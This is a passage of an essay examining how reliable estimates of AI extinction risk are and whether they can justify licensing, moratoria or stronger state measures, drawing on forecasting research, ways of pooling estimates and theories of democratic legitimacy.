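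Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it can take a very large number of forecasts to detect from scores that someone exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so she exaggerates every smaller risk. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would come out ahead on the logarithmic score, a standard scoring method, and about a trillion on the Brier score, another standard method. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Someone who gives 1 percent to an event with a one-in-a-million chance will therefore almost always lose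 only 0.01², or 0.0001 points.

These numbers are so large partly because the example mixes rare events with ordinary ones. A more direct test would use only the events to which a forecaster gave a 1 percent chance. If none of 300 such independent events occurred, that would be strong evidence that her estimates were too high, since it would happen only 5 percent of the time if 1 percent were right. But it is hard to find 300 independent events that resemble AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore holds because there are no comparable events, not because of the arithmetic of scoring.

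They also suspect the estimates tend to be too high. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability loses infinitely many points if it happens, so one who can't decide between 0.01 percent and 1 percent has some reason to state the higher figure.

### From unreliability to illegitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government must explain why it is using force, and that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that wanted to ban companies from publishing AI models for anyone to download would have to persuade the people who benefit from such models to give them up. A panel's 3 percent estimate of extinction risk would be a poor justification if the forecasters couldn't explain how they reached it.

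They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. They point out that nobody is asking governments to restrict freedom because the estimates are low.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Häggström, who wants developers to prove that their AI is safe. Both sides can agree that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that the state may not restrict an AI company, whereas Häggström infers that the company may not expose everyone else to the risk. More accurate forecasts would make it less urgent to decide whether the company or the public should bear the burden of this uncertainty, but they wouldn't settle the question.

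The defensive argument favours Häggström when the coercion falls only on developers. Like a drunk driver who wants to keep his keys, they have to show that they can proceed safely, and they can't do that by pointing out that nobody has measured the chance of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is more convincing when the coercion falls on bystanders, who have created no risk and so don't have to show that they are safe.

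### Can anyone do without a probability?

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who reject the numbers still rely on estimates of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against restricting AI development and write that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked in a comment whether uncertainty counts against both sides. If nobody can forecast the risk from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can forecast that a restriction would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor could drop that claim and rely on the burden of proof alone, but their advice would then be much weaker.

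Describing a risk in words can hide the estimate behind it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that numbers don't communicate anything, and add that 15 percent is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. But they could tell that they disagreed with Khan only because she gave a number. If she had called the risk "small", they might have agreed with her. Their remark also implies that they would set the threshold for optimism at around 0.015 percent, so they evidently have some idea of what size of risk would worry them.

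Stating estimates as numbers can also bring out people's reasons. Suppose one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10 percent, and someone asks how their estimates would change if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first says hers would rise to one in a thousand. The second says his would barely change because he already expects such attacks. They have now identified an event that bears on their disagreement, which they might never have found by arguing about whether the risk was "serious".

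Forecasting has had successes with events that seemed hard to classify. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 percent by February 11, 2022, when some commentators were still saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on February 24. But wars have many precedents, and this question was settled within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts, and they also approve of forecasting how AI will affect jobs or perform on particular tests.

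Harford (2026) resumed the argument after Hubinger's post. *The problem with P(doom)* describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock held pundits accountable by tying their forecasts to measurable outcomes, setting deadlines and waiting. This method isn't much use for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check them if they came true. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and then said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

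Tetlock is now part of a project that tries to get round the problem by having AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. The forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked against events, and may tell us something about the larger ones. The systems put the chance of the largest at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. This is a sensible way to find out whether forecasters understand accidents and misuse, but it has the same weakness as the terrorism example, because an AI that deliberately kills everyone may have little in common with one that crashes a bank.

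Harford also objects that even an accurate forecast can omit what a decision-maker needs to know. A computer company once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether that power would come from its mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the precise probability of extinction would still not know what to ban.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he was unsure how worried to be and the stakes were so high. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This seems right, whether the risk is 1 percent or 30. But the mathematicians are volunteers, so if their work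 doesn't lower the risk, they will have wasted only their own time. The same calculation would also support a missile strike that someone believed would lower the risk by the same amount, and other people would suffer the consequences if that belief were wrong.

### What the first results show

The 2022 tournament is the best available evidence on whether any group of forecasters deserves more trust. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened.

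Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The gap between the most and least accurate of these groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance, while a sample of educated members of the public did far worse. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. Those rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur. A rule that predicts no change will be right about extinction until extinction happens, so whether forecasters beat it is little evidence of who understands the danger.

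The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks, including human extinction, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to favour either the worried forecasters or the sceptics. This also weakens an argument that Narayanan and Kapoor made before these results came out, that anyone who used the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters' because earlier research had found that experts in a subject forecast less well.

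Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
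| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

The four results are only weak evidence that the experts' higher estimates of extinction are also more accurate, because the results are closely related and should count as something closer to one result than four. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and less accurate. For 2024 they expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect more progress than other people do, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI.

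The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was low partly because they were confident that advanced AI was far away. The results undermine that confidence, but the superforecasters' views about what would happen after advanced AI arrived remain untested.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of forecasts of AGI itself in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted the report, and researchers at the think tank RAND directed and checked it. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. Sarma and colleagues know of no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

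### How the wording changes the answer

A reliable estimate should not depend much on how someone asks for it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction through AI by 2100, the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, it first gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

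titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency for any number that people have just seen to pull their guesses towards it. Lightning makes people think of tiny chances, while percentages make them think of whole numbers between 1 and 100. At least one of the two medians must be wildly wrong. Experts who have thought about AI for years may be harder to move, but most of the published estimates, including theirs, are percentages.

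Small differences in definition also affect experts' answers. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked some of them when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when all human labour would be automated. The median dates were 2047 and 2116, as Sarma and colleagues note. The answer to the second question also depends on how quickly employers adopt the machines, but this probably doesn't explain a gap of 69 years.

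A dispute over the first report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows that organisers can misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. That percentage can differ from the chance of rapid progress. Suppose an expert puts the chance at 20 percent, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid progress" if it happens and 10 percent if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 percent.

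Critics pointed this out and the institute corrected the wording. Its original approach was reasonable, because it can check in 2030 how the panel votes, whereas nobody can check objectively whether progress was "rapid". But at least one participant had misread the question, and others probably did too. The mistake doesn't affect the panel's 2026 forecasts of catastrophe, which already assume either slow or rapid progress. However, combining those forecasts into one overall risk requires a probability of rapid progress, and the 23 percent isn't one.

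### What unreliability does to a threshold

Suppose a government's advisers put the chance of extinction within ten years between 0.1 and 30 percent and can't narrow the range. The government is considering three measures and, for simplicity, assumes that any one of them would remove the whole risk. If it knew the exact probability, it would require at least 0.1 percent for licensing, 1 percent for a moratorium and 10 percent for a missile strike. The first threshold matches the British limit on risk to the public over a decade, and the other two are only illustrations. The government could respond to the range in at least four ways.

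Anyone making a decision has to act as though the risk had some size, and ignoring the estimates amounts to treating it as zero. That is a reason to use a best guess, but the range of 0.1 to 30 percent doesn't determine one. If every percentage in the range is equally likely, the average is 15 percent. If every doubling is equally likely, so that the risk is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 percent as between 10 and 20, the average is about 5 percent. The strike would be justified at 15 percent but not at 5, and the advisers said nothing that favours either assumption.

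The average also depends heavily on the top of the range, which people may set too high out of modesty, even though ignorance about an event is no reason to think it fairly likely. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5 percent chance of erupting within fifty years, because it would feel arrogant to be 99 percent sure that it won't. The scientific estimate is about 0.007 percent.

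A government could **require the whole range of estimates to cross the threshold** before using coercion. Under this rule, licensing just qualifies and the other two measures don't. The rule protects people from coercion based on one alarming guess, but it makes the result depend entirely on the lowest estimate, so greater uncertainty would always favour the developers. If one respected adviser put the risk at one in a million, the government could not even require a licence, however worried everyone else was.

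**Graver coercion should require stronger evidence**, as it does in court. To win an ordinary civil case, a claimant has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. American courts require something in between, clear and convincing evidence, before a state can commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. That example is especially relevant because it concerns what a person might do, rather than what they have done.

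If the risk lies within the range, the government can be sure that it is at least 0.1 percent, which is enough for licensing. The threshold for a moratorium is 1 percent. The government can be 97 percent sure that the risk is above that if every percentage in the range is equally likely, but only 60 percent sure if every doubling is equally likely, so that a risk of 1 to 2 percent is as likely as one of 2 to 4 percent. A moratorium might therefore meet the middle standard or miss it. Under the same two assumptions, the government can be 67 or 19 percent sure that the risk exceeds the threshold for the strike, and neither is close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

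Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a similar graded standard in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They would require more justification for a measure that acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process, and still more for each additional feature a measure has. They have misuse in mind, where the criminal is more directly responsible than the company whose AI he used. If the danger is that a company loses control of its own system, the company is responsible, so restricting it should require less justification on that count.

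Courts require strong proof because they consider it much worse to imprison an innocent person than to release a guilty one. The comparison with courts is weaker for extinction, because wrongly doing nothing could kill everybody. Yet courts require as much proof against a suspected mass murderer as against a suspected burglar, even though releasing a mass murderer would be far more dangerous. A threshold deontologist has a similar reason to insist on evidence before harming bystanders, since a constraint that any sufficiently frightening story could override would protect nobody.

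One option is to apply a precautionary principle. The usual version comes from environmental policy. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2018) extends the idea to AI, on the grounds that the stakes are high and the matter is too urgent for policymakers to wait for the science.

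Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, but that doesn't help governments choose between measures. A stronger version requires them to act as though the worst credible estimate were true. In the example that estimate is 30 percent, which is high enough to justify all three measures. But the strike might start a nuclear war, so a government that assumed the worst about both dangers would have to order the strike and also refuse to order it. The principle is more useful for licensing, where a mistake would at worst delay a product or keep it from being released.

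| Response to the range | Licensing (0.1 percent) | Moratorium (1 percent) | Missile strike (10 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Yes | Yes | Only if it is 15 percent, not 5 |
| Whole range must cross | Just | No | No |
| Stronger evidence for graver coercion | Yes | Depends how likelihood is spread over the range | No |
| Strong precautionary principle | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it also forbids the strike |

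Licensing passes on every line, so a government could adopt it without settling how reliable the forecasts are. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to the bottom of the range, which does affect the result. If the range ran from one in a million to 30 percent, with every doubling equally likely, the risk would be slightly more likely to be below 0.1 percent than above it, but the average would still be above 2 percent. The unreliability of the forecasts is a serious objection to the missile strike on any view that requires more than a best guess.

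### Policies that do well whatever the probability

Another approach is to adopt policies that would help whatever the risk of extinction, even if it were negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also argue that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity.

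Kapoor and Narayanan mainly propose resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They want governments to pay for finding security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. These measures would help against human attackers, or in some cases a natural pandemic, even if AI never became a threat. A ban on releasing powerful models, by contrast, might gain only a few months before others caught up.

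In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation to pursue this approach. They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and institutions change will limit its effects. They favour a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, the most neglected part. They also want to measure progress towards self-improving AI, which many forecasts of disaster rely on. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. The team plans to repeat the tests with better models. A series of such results would be more informative than another round of estimates, because it could show either side to be wrong.

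Sarma and colleagues also look for measures that are useful in every scenario, such as technical expertise within government and the capacity to test AI systems. They compare this to military planners preparing for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could likewise decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI systems becoming able to complete several-week software projects by themselves or automating more than half of AI research. But AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, with little effect on policy, so setting triggers in advance doesn't guarantee that governments will respond when they are met.

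Some robust measures are coercive but can be justified without an estimate of extinction risk. Unless the law requires it, companies that sell synthetic DNA might not screen every order, and AI developers might not let outsiders test their models.

Measures that are worth having at any probability may not be enough if the risk is high. The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also asked whether policies shouldn't help in that case as well as when the risk is low. Better-defended hospitals would be welcome at any probability, but they might do very little against a superintelligent AI trying to kill everyone. If the risk were 30 percent, a government that adopted only such measures could leave most of it in place. It could wait for better evidence before going further, but waiting is safe only if the evidence arrives before the danger. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI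 comes in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before they have that evidence.

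## Whose estimate should count

A government that has to decide before the evidence arrives must rely on somebody's estimate. The published estimates differ so much that choosing the adviser can amount to choosing the policy. Knowing the most about a danger also doesn't entitle someone to act on it. A weather forecaster, for example, may be the best judge of whether a storm is coming but has no power to close the roads.

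### Researchers, specialists and forecasters

AI researchers are the obvious people to ask because they understand how the systems work, there are thousands of them, and many are academics with no ties to an AI company. But someone can be very good at training AI models without having thought much about whether people could lose control of one. Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe.

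People who know the arguments for AI risk may be more worried because the arguments persuaded them, or because only people who were already worried studied them. Theologians know the arguments about God better than anyone, but most of them believed in God before they began studying. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by the health economist Bates, draws on a survey of 42 people who follow the subject. Assuming that someone builds AGI, they put the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at 23 percent on average, but the 14 who called themselves experts put it at 39 percent. Bates attributed the gap to selection, but the survey can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to pick researchers at random, have half of them study the arguments, and see whether their estimates changed.

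Specialists in existential risk have spent the longest on the question and have heard most of the objections. But their reasons are probably more useful than their numbers, given how people enter the field. In Bates's survey, nearly all of the gap between the experts and the rest came from a single step, whether an AI that had gained some power would disempower nearly everyone. The experts put the probability of this at 76 percent, compared with 57 percent for the whole group. A government could question specialists closely about that step without adopting their overall figure.

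Superforecasters have no stake in AI and are good at weighing evidence, so they are a useful check on people who have spent years in one debate. But their track record comes from short-range questions, and they underestimated recent AI progress even more than the experts did. Relying on them alone to judge the risk from systems unlike any that exist would be odd.

The public is a poor source for the probability, since a change of wording moved their median estimate from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million. But the argument for coercion also depends on a threshold for how much risk of death is worth accepting for the sake of new medicines or cheaper goods. Setting that threshold isn't a technical question, and the people who would bear the risk have at least as good a claim to answer it as any researcher.

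### Insiders and their interests

Employees of the leading AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as what unreleased models can do. They also have money and reputations at stake. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) likewise thinks that such warnings can advertise the technology's power.

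The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that stories of this kind are clearly false. He says that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, and cites a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and he thinks such warnings would be a remarkably stupid way to make money.

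The timing is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, because they had no product to advertise yet, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. People who expected AI to become enormously powerful were the most likely to found AI companies, so a founder's long-held belief in its power partly explains why he founded one.

Interests can also push estimates down. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon, whose resignation began the September dispute, wrote that the fear was not a marketing stunt and that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible. An employee who owns shares in the company could lose a lot of money if a government banned its product. Social pressure can push estimates in either direction. An employee who puts the risk at 50 percent will have to explain to friends why they still work there, so it is easier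 to say 5 percent. But in an office where most people say 25 percent, a colleague who says 0.1 percent may look careless.

Insiders' actions are also hard to interpret. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of roughly 10 to 25 percent while their companies keep developing AI. This could mean that they don't believe their own figures, as a cynic would say, or that they believe them but think someone else would build it if they stopped.

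Nobody can work out how far these pressures have shifted a particular person's estimate, or even in which direction. Courts often deal with interested witnesses, and one way they do so is by demanding documents. A regulator could require the companies to hand over test results and incident reports, and have people who own no shares in the companies assess them. This would use the inside knowledge without relying on Hubinger's 10 percent or anyone else's number.

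### Why 241 language models count for so little

AI systems have now given estimates too. In November 2026, Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each available reasoning setting. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models gave between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7 percent for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13 percent at the highest. Newer models agreed more closely with one another. In 88 percent of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

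The models' agreement on about 10 percent is less impressive than the same agreement would be among 241 people who had each studied the question separately. Developers train the models on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys and the arguments about them, and then adjust how they answer. About 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and other models may have drawn on them without saying so. Models trained on this debate will each tend to give something like its average estimate.

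A standard formula shows how little information such agreement can provide. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, averaging them is as informative as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent estimates. If ρ is 0.5, estimates from 241 models are as informative as 241/121, or about two, independent estimates. Adding a thousand more models would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is probably high because the models share sources.

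Kauk warns that the models' estimates may suggest a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among humans. A government that averaged the models' 10 percent estimate with the researchers' survey would also count the researchers' views twice. The models' estimates could be more informative if they were based partly on information the models have about their own abilities. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

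People have a milder version of the same problem. Many specialists in existential risk have read the same few books and argued with the same colleagues, so agreement among fifty of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people who reached their judgements independently.

### When equally informed people disagree

Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic look at a restaurant bill and split it in their heads. One gets $38 each and the other gets $41. It seems clear that neither should stay confident. Philosophers call the general idea the conciliatory view, which holds that someone who learns that an equally informed and equally careful person disagrees should move towards that person's opinion.

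The view has many critics. Justin defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, while acknowledging that one philosopher has written its obituary and another has declared that there is no hope for it. A common objection is that one of the friends may have added correctly. The bill gives her an excellent reason for her answer, and it seems strange that she should abandon that answer because someone else made a mistake. The usual reply is that she can't tell which of them made the mistake, since the wrong answer would feel just as right.

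The conciliatory view doesn't support using disagreement as a reason to ignore the high estimates, as people often do. If a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.4 percent and a worrier who puts it at 25 percent regard each other as equals, each must move towards the other's estimate. The halfway point is 12.7 percent, more than thirty times the sceptic's original figure.

The sceptic and the worrier may each deny that the other is an equally good judge, but they need a reason other than the disagreement itself. Calling someone a bad judge because she said 25 percent assumes an answer to the question in dispute. The sceptic can fairly point out that people who work on AI risk were probably worried before they started, and the worrier can fairly point out that the sceptic has never read the main arguments. If both are partly right, both should move their estimates towards the other's, though perhaps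 less than halfway. Someone whose estimate is just above the threshold for a measure should be much less sure that the measure is justified after learning that equally informed people put the risk far below that threshold.

It is also unclear what number is halfway between 0.4 and 25 percent. The average of the two probabilities is 12.7 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds, 1 to 249 and 1 to 3, is about 1 to 27, or 3.5 percent.

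### Three estimates and three averages

If a government's three advisers put the chance of extinction at 0.4, 5 and 25 percent, the government could combine their estimates in at least three ordinary ways.

- **Mean:** add them and divide by three, which gives 10.1 percent.
- **Median:** take the middle one, 5 percent.
- **Geometric mean of odds:** turn the estimates into odds of 1 to 249, 1 to 19 and 1 to 3. Multiply 249 × 19 × 3 to get 14,193 and take the cube root, which is about 24.2. Odds of 1 to 24.2 are a probability of about 4.0 percent.

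A 10 percent cut-off would allow a missile strike if we used the mean, but not if we used either of the other two measures, even though the advisers' views about AI are the same in each case. The table shows what happens when one adviser gives a more extreme answer.

| The three estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 5 and 25 percent | 10.1 percent | 5 percent | 4.0 percent |
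| One in a million, 5 and 25 percent | 10.0 percent | 5 percent | 0.26 percent |
| 0.4, 5 and 90 percent | 31.8 percent | 5 percent | 11.0 percent |

The mean barely changes when a sceptic becomes far more sceptical, but a high estimate raises it steeply. The geometric mean of odds responds to extremes in both directions, so one adviser who says one in a million can bring the result below a 1 percent threshold for a moratorium. An adviser who says exactly zero brings it to zero whatever the others think. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, even when an adviser has good evidence for one of them.

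The mean makes most sense when one of the advisers is right and we can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this case and adds that only the mean keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50 percent to a different one and 25 percent to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5 percent, for a total of about 97 percent, while the mean gives each a third. The mean also suits decisions in which harm counts in proportion to its probability, as under the expected-harm rule.

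The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when each adviser has already weighed all the evidence, including the others' views, because a very low estimate may then reflect something the others don't know. On about 850 settled Metaculus questions, the geometric mean was somewhat more accurate than the mean, though giving recent forecasts more weight mattered more than which of the two was used. The median is safest when some answers may be careless or dishonest. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, the mean is about one in 100, but the median is still one in 100 million.

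No formula for combining estimates can be right in every case. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are each dealt one of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. Ann and Bob each look at their own card and give Carol a 50 percent chance of winning. Any average of their estimates is 50 percent, but Carol is certain to win, because if Ann or Bob had the king, they would have given her no chance. To combine estimates well, we need to know what evidence each person had.

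Bates's essay started a dispute over this choice. Bates asked people for the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's estimate. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. A single low answer makes the product low, however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60 percent, one of 10 percent and one of 100 percent give about 1.3 percent. About half of the 5,000 results were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were 50 percent or more. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6 percent, while multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7 percent.

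Critics accepted the simulations but objected to the headline figure of 1.6 percent. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3 percent or 33 percent, the risk before the toss is 18 percent, and a sensible person would bet accordingly. One critic put the ordinary mean of Bates's simulations at 9.65 percent, about six times the headline figure.

Bates conceded that there might be no principled reason to prefer the geometric mean here, but cared more about the spread. In one of Bates's examples, some houses in a neighbourhood have a 1 percent chance of catching fire each year, while those wired by a bad electrician have a 50 percent chance. The average is 10 percent, but no house has that risk, so a buyer should find out who wired the house.

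Each side has a point about a different decision. If a government can find out which kind of world it is in, Bates's argument supports inspections and research before harsher measures. If it has to decide now and the simulations fairly represent its uncertainty, the critics' mean is the better guide. In either case, it should choose the method before it sees the estimates, so that it can't pick whichever average supports what it already wanted to do.

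### Being right and being in charge

Even a perfect estimate would not settle who may use force because of it. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding people. A state's commands are legitimate, in his terms, if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. He calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer authority or legitimacy from knowledge. He writes, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows far more than her patient, but she is permitted to operate mainly because the patient consents.

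Hardly anyone has consented to their government, so Estlund needs something else to justify its power. He proposes that a justification for coercion must be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. People who are crazy or vicious, such as those who think their race should rule others, don't qualify, but many who are simply mistaken do. Even if the pope knew God's will, a state wouldn't be entitled to coerce atheists on Catholic grounds, because they can reasonably doubt that he knows it.

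Estlund used the same reasoning in a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether economists should have more say in politics. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, he argued that if reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, the economists' expertise can't justify giving them power over those citizens, even if the doubts are wrong. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us", and that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would. In *On Bosses*, Estlund agreed that majorities are bosses too and said that some bosses are legitimate, but not merely because they know best.

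Caplan is right that numbers alone justify little, but Estlund's theory doesn't depend on them. Estlund says that if fairness were all that mattered, we could decide everything by tossing a coin, which gives everyone the same influence. Democracy also needs some tendency to reach good decisions. He compares it to a jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. Similarly, a licensing law could bind an AI company even if the true risk were tiny, as long as the legislature had properly considered the matter.

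On this view, elected authorities have the best claim to decide what to do about the risk, even though they have no special talent for estimating it. Expert estimates are evidence for them to consider, and a legislature that refused to hear that evidence would weaken its claim to decide. The case against relying on politicians is that they have interests too, such as winning the next election and staying ahead of rival countries. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that ignores a danger for such reasons isn't weighing the evidence carefully.

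In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Fabienne Peter argues more modestly that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise isn't available. That fits AI extinction well, since nobody has shown that they can forecast it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), which is about the values that AI systems should follow, similarly argues that when we don't know the right answer, a political justification has to fill the gap that theory leaves.

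If experts could demonstrate that superintelligence would kill everyone, Peter's argument would no longer apply, but Estlund's still would, because even a correct expert would have to be acceptable to people with qualified views. In practice the difference might be small, since a person who denied overwhelming evidence of such a danger would no longer seem to have a qualified view.

### The people exposed to the risk

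Estlund's test belongs to a wider tradition which holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, that the rules governing our common life must be justifiable or acceptable to everyone over whom they claim authority. Taken strictly, this requirement could rule out almost any AI law, because a well-informed developer might sincerely put the risk at 0.01 percent, and nobody could call that view crazy or vicious. The encyclopedia's *Public Justification* lists, among the standard objections to such theories, the "empty set" objection that no law at all may be acceptable to everyone.

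A developer who demands a justification also overlooks other people's claim to one. Suppose a woman living near a datacentre thinks that what the company is building there could kill her children. If she chains herself to the gate, the police will remove her, so the state uses force whichever side it takes. The rule that lets the company proceed relies on the belief that the risk is low enough, which she reasonably rejects. She has as good a claim to a justification as the developer. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the democratic principle that people should have input into public decisions that affect them. Its examples are loans and university admissions, but the principle applies at least as strongly when a decision could kill people.

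This also shows why the comparison with religion is imperfect. A state can leave an atheist alone without making his Catholic neighbours worse off, but if it leaves a mistaken developer alone, the developer's neighbours may all die. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs gives little guidance here, since both banning and permitting the work depend on controversial beliefs about the risk. A deontologist might still say that coercing someone is worse than allowing a risk, but a licensing law would coerce the developer, who is helping to create the risk.

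If both sides had a veto, there could be neither a law nor a permission. Each side can reasonably demand instead a fair hearing in a procedure that is reasonably good at getting things right. A national legislature provides this only for its own citizens, and Americans are about 4 percent of the people whom an American company might put at risk. Congress has a good claim to license that company, but a poor one to decide for everyone that the risk is worth taking. It has no democratic authority over the people near a foreign datacentre it might want to bomb, because they never had a vote.

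### What the public and the insiders ask for

Hendrix compares five American polls from 2026, and in each a majority wanted AI to go more slowly or thought it was moving too fast.

| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
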